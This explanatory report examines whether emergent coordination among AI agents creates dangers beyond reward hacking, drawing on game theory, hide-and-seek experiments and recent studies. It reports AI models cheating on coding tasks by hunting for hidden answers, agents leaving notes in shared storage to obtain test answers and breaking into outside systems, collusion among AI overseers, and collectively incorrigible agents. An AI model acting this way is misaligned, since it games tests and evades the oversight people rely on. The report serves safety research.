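# Emergent Coordination Among AI Agents and Whether It Creates Dangers Beyond Reward Hacking

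## What reward hacking and emergent coordination are

Emergent coordination is joint behaviour that a group of AI agents develops, in training or in use, without anyone programming, requesting or directly rewarding it. Agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated world have learned to barricade themselves in together. According to OpenAI, agents it was testing in July 2026 left one another notes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reward hacking is an older worry and needs only one agent. It happens when a program gets a high score without doing what its designer meant the score to measure. If a group's misbehaviour is simply reward hacking by many agents, better-designed scores and closer monitoring of each agent ought to deal with it. Otherwise, a developer could check every agent, find nothing wrong, and still not know what they will do together.

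### A single agent and its reward

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns this rule from rewards instead of following one written by hand. The agent acts, a reward function returns a number, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher numbers more likely.

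*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives about the smallest example that has all the parts. An agent in a corridor of three cells can step left or right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else earns a reward, and each step of delay multiplies a future reward by 0.9. Let v be the expected discounted reward for an agent that starts in the middle cell and keeps moving right. Then v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × v, because a failed step leaves the agent facing the same problem one step later, so v = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.98. The same calculation for the left-hand cell gives about 0.86. An untrained agent wanders and occasionally reaches the right-hand cell, and training gradually changes its behavior to the policy "always move right".

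### Reward hacking

The reward is the training procedure's only information about what the designer wants. Suppose the designer of the corridor wanted the agent to carry a parcel to the right-hand cell, but wrote a reward that depends only on arrival. The agent then earns the same reward whether or not it brings the parcel.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this gap an exact form. They distinguish the true reward, which stands for what the designer cares about, from the proxy, which is the number the agent actually receives. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

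J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the thing the score stood for.

Their worked example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the robot is rewarded only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2, so the reward favors the worse option. If the robot is also rewarded for the bedroom, the problem disappears, even though the kitchen still earns no reward. Rewarding every room can also go wrong. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, and the robot gets 1 for each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 and is worth 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 3. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same rewards would be safe. It is hard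 to tell by inspection which simplifications are harmless.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that if an agent may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only when one of them ranks all policies equally. Nearly every useful score is therefore hackable in principle, but the theorem doesn't establish whether any particular agent has hacked anything. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise argues that hackability alone does not establish whether the trained policy does good or harm.

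*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by how a policy behaves. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In the paper's example, the proxy for a fleet of self-driving cars is the average speed of traffic. The cars block the on-ramps, which speeds up highway traffic and raises the average but leaves drivers on the ramps stuck. Skalse and colleagues describe training runs from earlier experiments in which proxy and true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly dropped while the proxy kept rising.

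Many bad outcomes are not reward hacking. A robot that sets out for the attic and gets stuck on the stairs has made an ordinary mistake, and its score falls along with the outcome. An agent may also learn the wrong goal from a good reward, because that goal matched the intended one in training and differs from it only later. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and repairing the score would not cure it. Sometimes the intended goal is at fault. If the traffic planners cared only about average speed, the cars on the ramps would be giving them what they wanted, and the planners would be to blame for the result.

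A clever solution can be hard to tell apart from a hack. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares two examples. An agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. The Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, a move that was pivotal in winning the game. Both systems found an unexpected route to a high score, but the Lego agent's score didn't correctly measure the intended task. The paper acknowledges that such solutions lie on a spectrum with no objective dividing line. OpenAI reports the same difficulty in its own training runs, where it often wants a capable agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts.

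In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) had to judge command by command whether a model was cheating. The study gave language models twenty programming tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and had each model attempt each task three times. Each task was a change the project had made long before, so a correct answer existed somewhere. Gui cut off the network and removed all later versions from the project's stored history. Browsing that history with a routine command counted as honest work, and so did reproducing a fix remembered from the training data. Cheating included deliberately looking for later versions, searching the raw storage for deleted ones, and searching the rest of the disk for the hidden tests or a newer copy of the source.

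Nearly all of the eight models tested made such attempts, and only two of the twenty tasks produced none. One model, working on a fault in a video decoder, recalled that a fix existed and tried to download it. It checked that the connection had really failed, searched the project for later changes, found nothing, and then worked out the fix by analysis. Reward hacking thus still occurs in the frontier models of 2026, including those with the skill to do the job. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that served as the baseline, showed no such behaviour, and Gui tested no GPT models. The Claude result may not hold far beyond coding. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model the institute examined in cybersecurity tests, including Anthropic's, tried to cheat some of the time. Gui thinks the habit is a shortcut that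 models learn in training environments where the answer does leak. That is plausible, but records of behaviour after training cannot confirm it.

### From one learner to a game

If a second agent is added to the corridor, it can block the way by standing in the middle cell. Whether moving right earns a reward then depends on what that agent does as well as on the corridor.

The standard model of the single-agent problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P, a reward R and a discount such as the corridor's 0.9. With several agents it becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define in the same terms. If s is the present state, s′ the next one and a an action, the two compare as follows:

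| | Chance of the next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | P(s′ given s, a) | R(s, a, s′) |
| n agents | P(s′ given s, a₁, …, aₙ) | Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′) for each agent i |

Each agent's action affects the next state and every agent's reward. Agent i's expected reward is therefore a function Vᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) of all the agents' policies, and no agent can maximise its own expected reward by considering only its own policy. Garrido-Merchán traces every difficulty of multi-agent learning to the replacement of a single action with a list of actions and a single reward with a list of rewards.

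If all the other agents keep their policies fixed, agent i is back to the single-agent problem and can treat them as part of the environment. Their behaviour averages out into a new transition rule and a new reward, giving agent i an ordinary Markov decision process whose best policy is the best reply to the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, mentions a simple method that relies on this, in which the other agents are treated as another source of noise and training proceeds as though there were a single learner. But when the others are also learning, their policies do not stay fixed. The blocker in the corridor changes its behaviour, and a policy that was the best reply earlier may no longer be.

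Markov games fall into three kinds, depending on how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so with two agents, one gains what the other loses. All other games are mixed, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as they do among firms in a market or drivers on a road. Team games such as hide-and-seek are cooperative within each team and competitive between teams, and Zhang and colleagues classify such games as mixed.

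Whether coordination is welcome depends on the kind of game. A designer who gives a team of agents a common reward hopes they will coordinate, but coordination among pricing programs that are supposed to compete is collusion.

### Equilibrium, coordination and emergence

An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. In a small game, you can find one by checking each cell of the payoff table. In the stag hunt, two hunters choose at the same time whether to hunt a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The first number in each cell is hunter A's payoff.

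| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt the stag, either one would drop from 4 to 3 by switching, so neither switches. If both hunt hares, either one would drop from 3 to 1. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. The other two are not, because each hunter would do better by switching. Both equilibria meet the definition equally well, but a cautious hunter would lean towards the worse one, since hunting the stag is the better choice only for a hunter who thinks the other will do so with a probability above two thirds.

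An equilibrium can also be worse for everyone than another outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

Agents coordinate when they choose interdependent actions to reach an outcome together. The stag hunters need to coordinate because each hunter's best choice depends on what the other does, while the prisoners can both end up defecting without any coordination.

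Agents that share a reward do not automatically coordinate. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents share every payoff and each has three actions. They earn 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second, and 4 if both choose the third. They lose 20 if one chooses the first and the other chooses the second, and any other mismatch earns nothing. Early in training, when each agent's partner is still acting at random, the first action earns an average of (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or about −3.3, the second about −4.7, and the third about 1.3. Both agents therefore drift to the third action and settle for 4, whereas a single controller choosing for both would have taken the 10 immediately. This failure involves neither a conflict of interest nor reward hacking.

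*Types and Forms of Emergence* sorts emergence into several types and quotes John Holland's doubt that the topic will ever "submit meekly to a concise definition". A common working definition, which *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) takes from De Wolf and Holvoet, counts as emergent any coherent pattern in the whole that arises from interactions among the parts. Some philosophers also require that nobody could have predicted the pattern from the parts or reduced it to them. This stricter sense is a poor choice for AI agents, since it would settle by definition a question that experiments should answer, which is whether groups really are harder to predict. In this report, behaviour is emergent if it came out of training or interaction and nobody programmed, instructed or directly rewarded it. For example, if a team is rewarded for winning and discovers that it wins more often when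 one member guards the door, the guarding is emergent because nobody rewarded it directly.

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a formula with safety in view. Let F be a test that returns "true" when a behaviour keeps to the designer's specification and "false" when it does not. Let π be the joint policy of the group and π₁ to πₙ the policies of its members. A property of the group is emergent when

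F(π) ≠ F(π₁) and F(π₂) and … and F(πₙ).

In words, testing the group gives a different verdict from testing each member separately and asking whether they all pass. The formula covers both good and bad surprises. Altmann and colleagues demonstrated a bad one in a small grid world of two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where each of two agents starts on one side and has its target on the other. They trained the agents separately and then ran them together, much as a warehouse might buy robots from two vendors. An agent that has only crossed alone has not learned who should give way. In this layout and one other, the combined agents performed markedly worse and failed in ways that could endanger safety in a real plant. This happened with simple planning programs as well as learned policies.

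An agent stuck in the gap has not hacked its reward, because it does badly on both the score and the task. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the broader term "multi-agent optimisation failure" for cases where an agent that can do well in some circumstances harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. Manheim considers these failures closely related to reward hacking, since both stem from an agent's imperfect model of the system it is acting in. But either can occur without the other. Gui's models hacked, or tried to, with no other agent present, and the agents in the gap got in each other's way without hacking. The disputed cases fit both descriptions, with agents together finding a way to a score that none of them has earned.

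### Agents built on language models

Much of the theory was developed for agents that play games. Such an agent typically starts as an untrained network and practises in one simulated world until its policy is good. Its actions are moves in that world. If two of these agents come to signal to each other, they have learned the signals by trial and error, and the signals may not work with a partner from a different training run.

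A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a large language model that has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A simple program, which Gui calls the harness, gives the model a written task. The model answers with text, which may include a request to use a tool such as a command line. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the running record and passes the whole record back to the model. This repeats until an answer contains no more requests. A message from another agent enters this loop as ordinary text, so two such agents can divide up a job in plain English within minutes of first contact, with no joint training and no change to either model.

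Agents can adapt to one another even without exchanging messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react to "too low" in the same way, the total overshoots, and the next correction overshoots in the other direction, so the group needs agents whose responses differ and fit together.

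Riedl tested for this by checking whether the joint state of several agents predicts what the group will do next better than their individual states do. With bare instructions, the groups showed patterns over time but little alignment between agents. Giving each agent a personality produced stable differences between them. These differences became complementary and served the goal only when Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do. The result was emergent in that nobody assigned the roles, but the useful part of the effect did not appear without the experimenter's instruction to consider the others.

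Coordination among OpenAI's agents may also not be fully emergent. The company trains its frontier models to work together through a collaboration tool. It later found rare cases in training where agents without access to the tool had left notes for one another in shared storage, a channel nobody had designed, for instance to ask for answers to test questions. OpenAI believes that this habit generalised from the training with the tool, and it found that further training reinforced it. Agents of this kind may therefore have been trained to cooperate even if they were never trained together, and outsiders seldom see the training records needed to judge how much of their coordination is emergent.

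## The argument that groups of agents bring new dangers, and the argument that they do not

A developer needs to know if making each agent safe is enough to make the group safe, regardless of whether OpenAI trained its agents to cooperate or they learned to by accident. Researchers have given opposite answers. They mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether to attribute a failure to the group or to one of its members.

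### The argument for new dangers

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a group does depends on how its members interact, as well as on what each member is like.
2. Harm can follow even though every agent pursues the goal its owner set.
3. Tests of single agents miss harm of this kind.
4. Therefore work on single agents, however good, leaves the problem unsolved.

Interaction between agents can cause failures even when each agent has learned a good rule. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40.

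*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a group's structure, such as who speaks after whom, determines what the group does, and that the alignment of its members (how well each one's aims match those of the people it serves) constrains only their local behaviour. Changing the order in which the agents spoke changed the outcome greatly, even when every agent had instructions to follow the same standards.

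Those who argue that groups bring no new dangers can accept all of this. If a language model's verdict changes with the order of the speakers, it has a weakness that a tester could find by giving the same text to that model alone. The experiments show that interaction exposes the weakness, but they don't settle whether it belongs to the group or to the individual model.

The claim that harm can come from faithful agents has its clearest support in a small model by Manheim. Several agents each control one quantity, xᵢ, and each agent's score is simply its own xᵢ. What they all really want is G, where

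G = a + Σxᵢ as long as Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ once Σxᵢ > T.

With ten agents, a = 0 and T = 100, the total and G are both 100 if every agent sets its quantity to 10. If every agent raises its quantity to 11, each score rises by 1 but G falls to −110. Manheim compares this to fishing in several regions at once, where each group can see only its local fish and the whole population collapses when the combined catch passes a threshold.

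This is partly reward hacking, since the scores went up and G went down, but whether an agent's score is hackable can depend on what the other agents do. Suppose that no agent can raise its quantity above 20, so none can reach the threshold alone (Manheim has a companion model with a similar limit). If the other nine stay at zero, an agent's score and its goal agree at every quantity it can reach, so the score is not hackable. Once the other nine raise theirs, the same score becomes hackable, though nobody has changed it.

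Agents can also do harm by faithfully serving owners who want different things. Hammond and colleagues say that capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. This claim depends largely on their narrow use of "aligned" for a system that acts on the values of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Other writers use the word for a system that does what is good, and an agent that helps to ruin a fishery fails that standard.

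The experimental support is weaker than the theory. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that across 12 tasks, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but met ethical specifications less well. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment does not carry over from members to groups, but concedes that none of the studies it cites establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so a sceptic can still argue that the flaws were there from the start.

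*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking steps and gave them to separate agents running Anthropic's Claude. A check on any one agent would have found a harmless-looking task. Anderson also grants that a test of a single agent might in theory bring out the same bad behaviour that the agent would show in a group, but the tester would have to play the other agents and guess what they might do.

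There is a great deal to guess, as Manheim illustrates with poker. Two players of Texas Hold'em who never bet can face about 3 trillion combinations of cards, and each further player multiplies that number by roughly a thousand. Letting the two players bet, with a cap of three rounds at each stage, raises the count to about 10¹⁸, comparable to a game among four players who never bet. But a single agent working on the open internet also faces more situations than anyone can test. The poker figures show that tests of single agents will miss things in practice, but not that this is unavoidable.

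### Whether to align one system first

Even if all three premises hold, work on single agents may still be the right place to start. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on preventing human extinction, sorted problems by the number of people and AI systems involved, from one person delegating to one system ("single/single") to many people delegating to many systems ("multi/multi"). Most technical safety research at the time concerned the single/single case, which they did not expect to last. They predicted that once someone built a powerful system that did what one person wanted, outsiders would want a share in controlling it, its makers might disagree about how to use it, and other groups would buy copies or build their own.

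They did not predict how this would turn out. They cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a hopeful example, because governments agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their example of a bad outcome was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden stock market fall that they attributed to competing firms' trading algorithms. They concluded only that it would be wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world urgently needs the answers.

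Critch developed the point in a March 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In its main story, companies run by automated managers compete to produce more and more until their production leaves no room for people, although each manager keeps its own board content along the way. Researchers who prioritized aligning individual systems replied that these managers were simply misaligned, since keeping a board happy from day to day while taking the company somewhere the board would hate is a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent. They argued that an honest adviser would have warned everyone of the disaster, and that governments that believed the warning would have had every reason to make a deal. Critch answered that the boards would loosen their own control because their rivals were doing so, and that researchers should therefore work on how such parties could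 reach agreements.

The critics have the stronger argument about the story, because a manager with sound aims would at least have told its board. Their reply is less convincing for the flash crash, which happened too fast for anyone to ask for advice.

### The argument against new dangers

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* describes the opposite view as the prevailing assumption in AI safety research: align each agent, and the group will inherit the result. Manheim quotes a related remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for whom specification gaming comes down to "errors in specifying the objective, period". Spelled out, the argument runs:

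1. To any one agent, the other agents are only part of its environment.
2. Some agent's policy chose every act that the group performs.
3. An agent with sound aims and judgement would refuse its part in a harmful outcome.
4. Therefore every failure of a group is a failure of at least one agent in it.

Treating the other agents as part of the environment is mathematically straightforward as long as their policies stay fixed. The usual reply is that this environment adapts to the agent. For example, if the blocker in the corridor learns, it will stand in the middle cell more often the more reliably the agent heads right, so the agent's past behavior changes its chance of being blocked.

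This reply is weaker than it seems. Expanding the state to include everything the blocker has learned so far and the rule by which it learns makes the problem a Markov decision process again, with a more complicated transition rule. Many single agents, such as trading programs whose orders move prices, already work in environments that respond to them. The main difficulty is that the agent cannot see what the blocker has learned, and the designer cannot test the agent in an environment that will exist only once the agent is working in it. This is a serious problem, but single agents also face a milder form of it.

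A better reply is that a developer who releases ten thousand copies of a model is choosing the policy for much of each copy's environment as well as for the copy itself. Treating the other agents as environment makes sense when choosing a policy for one agent, but here any change to the model also changes each copy's surroundings. Critch and Krueger note that it can be useful to view such a collection either as many systems or as one composite system. If it is one system, the group's failure is indeed a single-agent failure, but nobody tested the composite agent.

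Harm may come from no particular act, even though some policy chose every act, almost by definition. Manheim mentions two pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of an ordinary biology book up to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose one program always sets its price at 0.99 times its rival's and the other at 1.25 times. Each round then multiplies the price by about 1.24, and a $50 book passes $20 million after about sixty rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a competitor with a steady price.

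Defenders of the argument can answer that a sensible seller would not ask $20 million for a textbook. Their argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that a sound agent would refuse its part. But an agent can refuse only if it knows what it is taking part in. In the threshold model, each agent sees only its own quantity, and the agents in the spying campaign saw only steps that looked harmless. Good intentions may not be enough either, since both drivers in the emergency-vehicle experiment were trying to make way.

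Hammond and colleagues agree that agents with the same goal can coordinate easily if they can talk, because one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. They expect failures between such agents to become rarer as AI improves, but they think greater ability could make things worse where the agents' objectives conflict with the outcome people want. A sound agent might ask before it acts, but a group of such agents is not always cautious. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can be collectively incorrigible even when each is corrigible, meaning willing to wait for human approval and to be corrected or switched off.

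Defining "sound judgement" to include foresight of what every other agent will do would save the argument, but it would also make it impossible to disprove, because after any disaster one could say that some agent should have known better. The argument would also stop being useful, since nobody knows how to train or test for such judgement. In OpenAI's interpretation of its July 2026 incident, training agents to work under an orchestrating agent helped make them defer to other agents. This deference is a trait of each agent, but it shows only when other agents are present.

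### Drexler on collusion

Groups might also be safer than their members. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made this case for highly capable systems that answer questions and might secretly agree to deceive the people asking. The remedy is to have several different systems propose answers while others look for faults, under conditions that make collusion hard to set up and hard to keep up. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates the argument, lists the conditions in pairs:

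| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few systems need to take part | many need to take part |
| it works even if some defect | a single defector ruins it |
| the systems share a history and objectives | their histories differ and their objectives clash |
| any system can communicate with any other | information flows only through a few narrow channels |
| they decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | they decide once and see little |
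| they all know that these conditions hold | they lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler thinks the right-hand column suits good engineering anyway, since people want varied proposals and independent critics. Sceptics reply that if twenty systems far cleverer than their overseers would all gain by cooperating, they will probably find a way to do so that the overseers did not foresee. They might even cooperate without exchanging messages, if each can predict what the others will do. Prediction should be harder among very different systems, which is a reason to take Drexler's point about diversity seriously. Hammond and colleagues complain that very few studies have investigated whether such safety schemes withstand collusion. A team of copies of one model that share storage and repeatedly attempt similar tasks falls in the left-hand column on most rows.

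Drexler's argument also gives some support to the view that groups of agents bring new dangers. If untrustworthy systems can form a trustworthy whole, then a group's safety can differ from that of its members, and there is no reason why the group should always be safer.

### What counts as new

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together, as the two drivers did. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Two prisoners who both defect are in conflict in this sense. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

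- Information asymmetries: agents hold private information, and may deceive one another.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole network.
- Selection pressures: training and competition favour undesirable traits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set up feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or they make threats that they cannot take back.
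- Emergent agency: a collection acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups give attackers new methods and new targets.

The classification leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. This is a sensible rule for a catalogue, but it means readers can't tell from the list's length how much of the risk from groups is new.

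A middle view is that groups of agents create no new problems, but give old ones more chances to occur and a way to spread. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) partly supports this view. It holds that every multi-agent system inherits the failures of single agents, but also that it adds cascades and emergent behaviour. A strict version of the middle view would accept only the first claim. If each agent has a 1% chance of cheating on a task, then 100 agents working independently have a 63% chance of producing at least one cheat. If that agent posts its method where the others will read it, the other 99 no longer need to discover it themselves.

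The middle view, that groups enlarge failures already present in single agents, is probably right about some failures and wrong about others. It does not fit the threshold model with a limit of 20, where an agent on its own does no harm and so there is nothing to enlarge. Even where the view is right, the size of the effect can matter more than its novelty, because a safeguard designed to catch one cheat in a hundred may not cope with a hundred cheats at once.

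### Three questions to ask of each case

One question is whether the failure would arise with a single agent. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) sorts risks this way, attributing scheming and sycophancy to a single agent with its tools, and coalitions and cascades to interaction among agents. A second question is whether the failure would disappear if each agent's reward were corrected to match what its owner wants. A third is whether testing each agent alone would reveal the failure. A fair test lets the tester write messages from imaginary colleagues, but the failure does not count as revealed if the tester had to learn from an accident which message to write.

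Four cases that are already familiar give different answers:

| | Would it arise with one agent? | Would correcting each reward remove it? | Would testing each agent alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that turned over the Lego block | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two separately trained robots at a narrow gap | No | No, the rewards were right already | No |
| Ten agents and a threshold, with a limit of 20 | No | Only in part, since no agent can see the total | No |
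| The prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes, but at a price | Yes, if the tester plays the other prisoner |

A case is ordinary reward hacking if the answer to all three questions is yes, and a danger that work on single agents does not address if all three answers are no. The prisoner's dilemma falls in between. If each agent's reward includes both agents' payoffs, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other does. But an owner who wanted an agent to look after one person's interests then has an agent that serves two people.

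## How teams learn to coordinate against each other

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained teams of agents to play games against each other and recorded what the agents learned. The three questions are easier to answer for these agents than for most because the researchers wrote and published the rewards. OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment is the most useful, since its agents learned to work together without being asked to and also developed tricks that the researchers didn't want.

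### The hide-and-seek arena

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a simulated arena with one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena has randomly placed walls that divide it into rooms, two ramps, and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them long enough to serve as walls. The agents are spheres that can move along the floor, turn, grab an object in front of them and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent sees unobstructed objects within a 135-degree cone in front of it, and 30 range sensors measure the distance to its surroundings on every side.

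Each game lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move, the hiders can run away or rearrange the arena, and nobody earns any reward. After that, every hider gets +1 at each step if all the hiders are out of sight, and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Because one visible hider lowers the whole team's reward, a hider gains by helping its partners hide. The only other part of the reward is a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside a square 18 metres across, so agents are not rewarded directly for using boxes, ramps or walls.

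The agents learned by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Hiders and seekers all ran the same network, so the two teams improved together and faced opponents near their own level. When the researchers gave each agent a separate network, the agents went through the same stages but needed more games.

Training used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the policy. A second network, the value network, estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its current situation. The algorithm then makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than estimated, and less likely if they led to less. Each step of delay multiplies a future reward by 0.998, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 82% of its value. Agents can therefore learn to move a box during the preparation phase, when doing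 so earns nothing, because it leads to reward later.

During training, the value network received information about the entire arena, including everything that walls and boxes hid from the agent. If a seeker was about to come round a corner, the network's estimate already accounted for it, so the training procedure was less likely to treat bad luck as a bad move. Each agent chose its actions using only its own view and memory. When the value network was also limited to the agent's own view, with the same computing budget, the agents never got past the third of the six stages.

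### Six stages

At first, the seekers simply chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. Chasing had worked against hiders in the open but was useless against a closed shelter, and the seekers took another 75 million games to find a response.

The seekers responded by dragging a ramp to the fort and jumping in. Locked boxes no longer kept the hiders safe, so they also had to account for objects on the far side of the arena. Within about 10 million games, the hiders learned to use the preparation phase to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelter. They probably adapted so quickly because they could already drag and lock things.

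Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because agents could move by applying a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the floor, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it took the box along. Bowen Baker told Inverse that this "box surfing" was probably what surprised the team most.

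The seekers could now use any unlocked box to get into the fort. The hiders learned to lock all unused boxes before building anything. This happened at some point in a run that *Inverse* puts at nearly 500 million games. The defence only partly worked. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence.

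Researchers call such a sequence an autocurriculum because the competing learners keep creating new problems for each other without anyone designing them. The reward never changed, but each discovery by one team changed what the other team's agents had to do to earn it.

The full sequence appeared in three independent training runs, but it depended on scale and variety. With the default settings, agents took 132 million games and 34 hours to reach the ramp defence, and runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached it. When the researchers removed the walls and fixed the number of agents, the boxes and the starting positions, only two stages appeared.

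### How the hiders divided the work

Hiders had 96 steps to deal with the ramps and close the shelter. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), they often had too little time for both to go after ramps, so one prepared the shelter while the other dealt with the ramps. The clearest example comes from a simpler arena with a single room in one corner, two boxes to block its doors, and a ramp that nobody could lock. The hiders learned to pull the ramp into the room before blocking the doors. In one recorded game, one hider fetched the ramp while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its partner.

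This is emergent coordination as defined earlier. The hider that fetched the ramp got the same reward as its partner, and neither was rewarded for touching an object. Splitting the work increased their reward only because an open door or a ramp left outside would have exposed them both.

Baker and colleagues also found that in the main arena, once hiders had learned to lock boxes to stop seekers from surfing on them, teams of two locked 25% more boxes in the preparation phase than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These gains are modest, since two hiders who shared the work perfectly might lock twice as many boxes as one, though some arenas had only three boxes, which limits how much a larger team could add. We would also expect these figures if each hider simply went for the nearest box. Passing a box to a partner is better evidence of coordination, although it is a single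 example.

One hider and one seeker, with no teammates, went through all six stages of the arms race as long as the arena had walls. Without walls, games with one to three agents a side reached four stages, while one-against-one games reached only two, with the hider running away and carrying a box as a shield. Baker and colleagues attribute this difference to reduced variety in training. A simpler explanation may be that a lone hider did not have time to enclose itself with boxes, while a team did.

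### Intended play and exploits

Shelters and ramps are intended play, at least in a loose sense. The researchers had put movable boxes and ramps in the arena and given the agents a way to lock them, although OpenAI admits that it did not know the arena supported some of the strategies. Other behaviours relied on mistakes in the simulation. Packt Hub reproduces OpenAI's list of them, some of which came from variants of the main arena:

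| Behaviour | Why it worked | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers ride on boxes | An agent can push itself along while standing on a box it holds | A different rule for movement |
| Hiders take a box and run away endlessly | Leaving the play area costs nothing | A penalty for leaving |
| Hiders push ramps out through the outside walls | The simulator handles contact between objects imperfectly | Better contact physics |
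| Seekers run at a wall with a ramp and launch themselves upward | The same imperfection | Better contact physics |

Endless running is the clearest case of reward hacking. The reward initially had no penalty for it, hiders exploited that omission, and adding a penalty fixed the problem.

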